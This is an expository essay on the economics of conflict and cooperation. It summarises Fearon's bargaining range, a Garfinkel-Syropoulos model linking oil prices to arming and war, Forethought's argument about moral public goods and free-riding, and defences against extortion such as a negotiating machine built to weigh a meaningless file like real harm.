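If war would cut off trade between two rivals, both have more to lose by fighting. In the worked example from Fearon's model, if war also made each side lose 0.1 in trade, the bargaining range would widen from 0.4–0.8 to 0.3–0.9. The rivals could then disagree more about their chances of winning and still find a deal.

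Tomasik expects trade to make people friendlier as well. He mentions farmers in Utah who sell alfalfa to China, which for them has gone "from enemy to customer". But he acknowledges that growing trade did not prevent the First World War, and the historian Margaret MacMillan thinks globalisation may have contributed to it by encouraging nativism.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade openness and the settlement of domestic disputes in the shadow of the future*, find that trade can make war more or less likely. They model two equal groups in a small country that dispute land containing oil. In each period, both groups divide their labour between making butter and guns, then either split the land or fight over it. They sell what they produce at world prices. War destroys part of one period's output, but the winner keeps all the land from then on and never has to arm again.

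A higher oil price makes the land more valuable, so the groups arm more. Suppose there are 100 units of land, each group has 100 units of labour, a war would destroy 20 per cent of that period's output, and each group cares as much about the whole future as about the present period. The formulas then imply that peace is unstable when a unit of oil sells for between about 0.7 and 10 units of butter, because a group would gain by abandoning the settlement and attacking.

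If oil sold for 0.5 at home, the land would be worth too little to justify an attack. If a new trade route raised the price to 3, the peace would collapse. If the price then rose to 12, peace would become possible again, because a war would destroy more oil wealth than the winner could save on arms. Both groups would still be heavily armed, since above a price of 4.5 they use all their labour to make guns and import their butter.

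A longer future makes the unstable range much wider. If the groups cared nine times as much about the future as about the present period, the range would run from about 0.04 to 90. War is always an equilibrium in this model, even at prices where peace is stable.

The model leaves out the main reason to think trade promotes peace, which is that war would interrupt trade. Garfinkel and Syropoulos expect that including this would make war less attractive, though fighting could still be better for both groups in some cases. They also say that existing studies have not settled whether trade brings peace between countries. Trade probably does more for peace when rivals depend on each other than when each sells a disputed resource to someone else.

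### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes how rivals who want unlimited resources for incompatible purposes could still have something to trade if they also share a weaker preference for a moral public good. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to factory farming.

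Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves or with a society that everyone values, but each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times more. If they act separately, they all make copies, and each gets 1,000 units of value. If they all build the society instead, each gets one unit from every galaxy, or a million in total.

Anyone who broke the agreement would do slightly better still, getting 999,999 units from the others and 1,000 from their own copies. This free-rider problem is why governments usually pay for public goods through taxes.

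Forethought also gives an example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. People first buy basic goods, which add less and less value. They value another dollar spent on copies at 0.025 and a dollar spent on the shared good at 5 × 10^−12. If all 10 billion agree to match each other's spending on the shared good, each dollar a person gives is worth 10 billion × 5 × 10^−12 = 0.05 to that person, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies.

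| Who decides | Basic goods | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Forethought concludes that spreading power widely is probably better, as long as people can still coordinate. It was hopeful about voluntary contracts at first but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. With advanced technology, people might alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to contribute.

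The argument is less helpful for two great powers on the brink of war. With only two owners, a joint project is worthwhile only if each values the shared good at least half as much as its private aims. Members of a smaller group may also gain more by cooperating only with each other. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values something that benefits the nation 100 times as much as something that benefits everyone, so would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. Cooperation within each nation could then leave the rivalry between nations as strong as before.

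A more speculative version is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains vast numbers of minds that decide in similar ways, a person who chooses the shared good gains evidence that many of the others do too. Free-riding then makes no sense, because it would be evidence that the others were also free-riding. This argument could persuade even a dictator, but only one who accepts a disputed theory of how to make decisions.

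Some people may dislike what others agree to do. Forethought mentions that people might cooperate to punish wrongdoers excessively. It also warns that a group whose members all value the same good is easier to threaten, because an enemy can target that good. It doesn't expect this to cancel the group's gains, but people who care mainly about preventing suffering would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

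### Deals that reward force and extortion

Most of these remedies leave the strong with more than the weak, and those who make the worst threats may get the best terms.

However, refusing to deal doesn't make the stronger side weaker. Even when the ecologists are much more likely to win, the welfarists do better by compromising than by fighting, so the animals would be worse off if the welfarists refused on principle. But this argument assumes that each side's strength is fixed, and rivals who expect to divide a prize according to their strength may waste much of it on arms.

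The sides could reduce this waste by dividing the prize according to how strong they were at some past date, since nobody can arm retroactively. The Peace of Westphalia did something similar with church property. Such a division will hold only if the balance of power doesn't shift too far. Suppose A and B were equally strong on the chosen date and split the prize equally, and that each would lose the equivalent of a fifth of the prize by fighting, whoever won. A will prefer its half to war until its chance of winning rises above 70 per cent.

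Extortion needs a different response from trade. The ecologists would preserve painful ecosystems even if no welfarist existed, so paying them to change is a trade. In Forethought's example of a threat, Alice would have no reason to hurt animals if Bob didn't care about them. Bob could therefore pay people to give up things they really want, but refuse to pay anyone who creates a harm in order to sell its removal. However, Alice could lie about her motives or redesign herself to want the harm.

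Bob could also adapt Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach by building a machine that negotiates for him and gives as much weight to the deletion of a meaningless file as to the animals' suffering. If Alice can threaten the file as easily as the animals, and the machine is equally likely to give in to either threat, she expects to gain 7 units either way. If she threatens the file and the machine refuses, no animals suffer.

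For the arrangement to work, Alice has to believe that the machine really cares about the file, and Bob has to avoid making the machine easier to threaten than he was. Alice also has to be indifferent between the two targets, so the arrangement would not protect against someone who wanted the animals to suffer.
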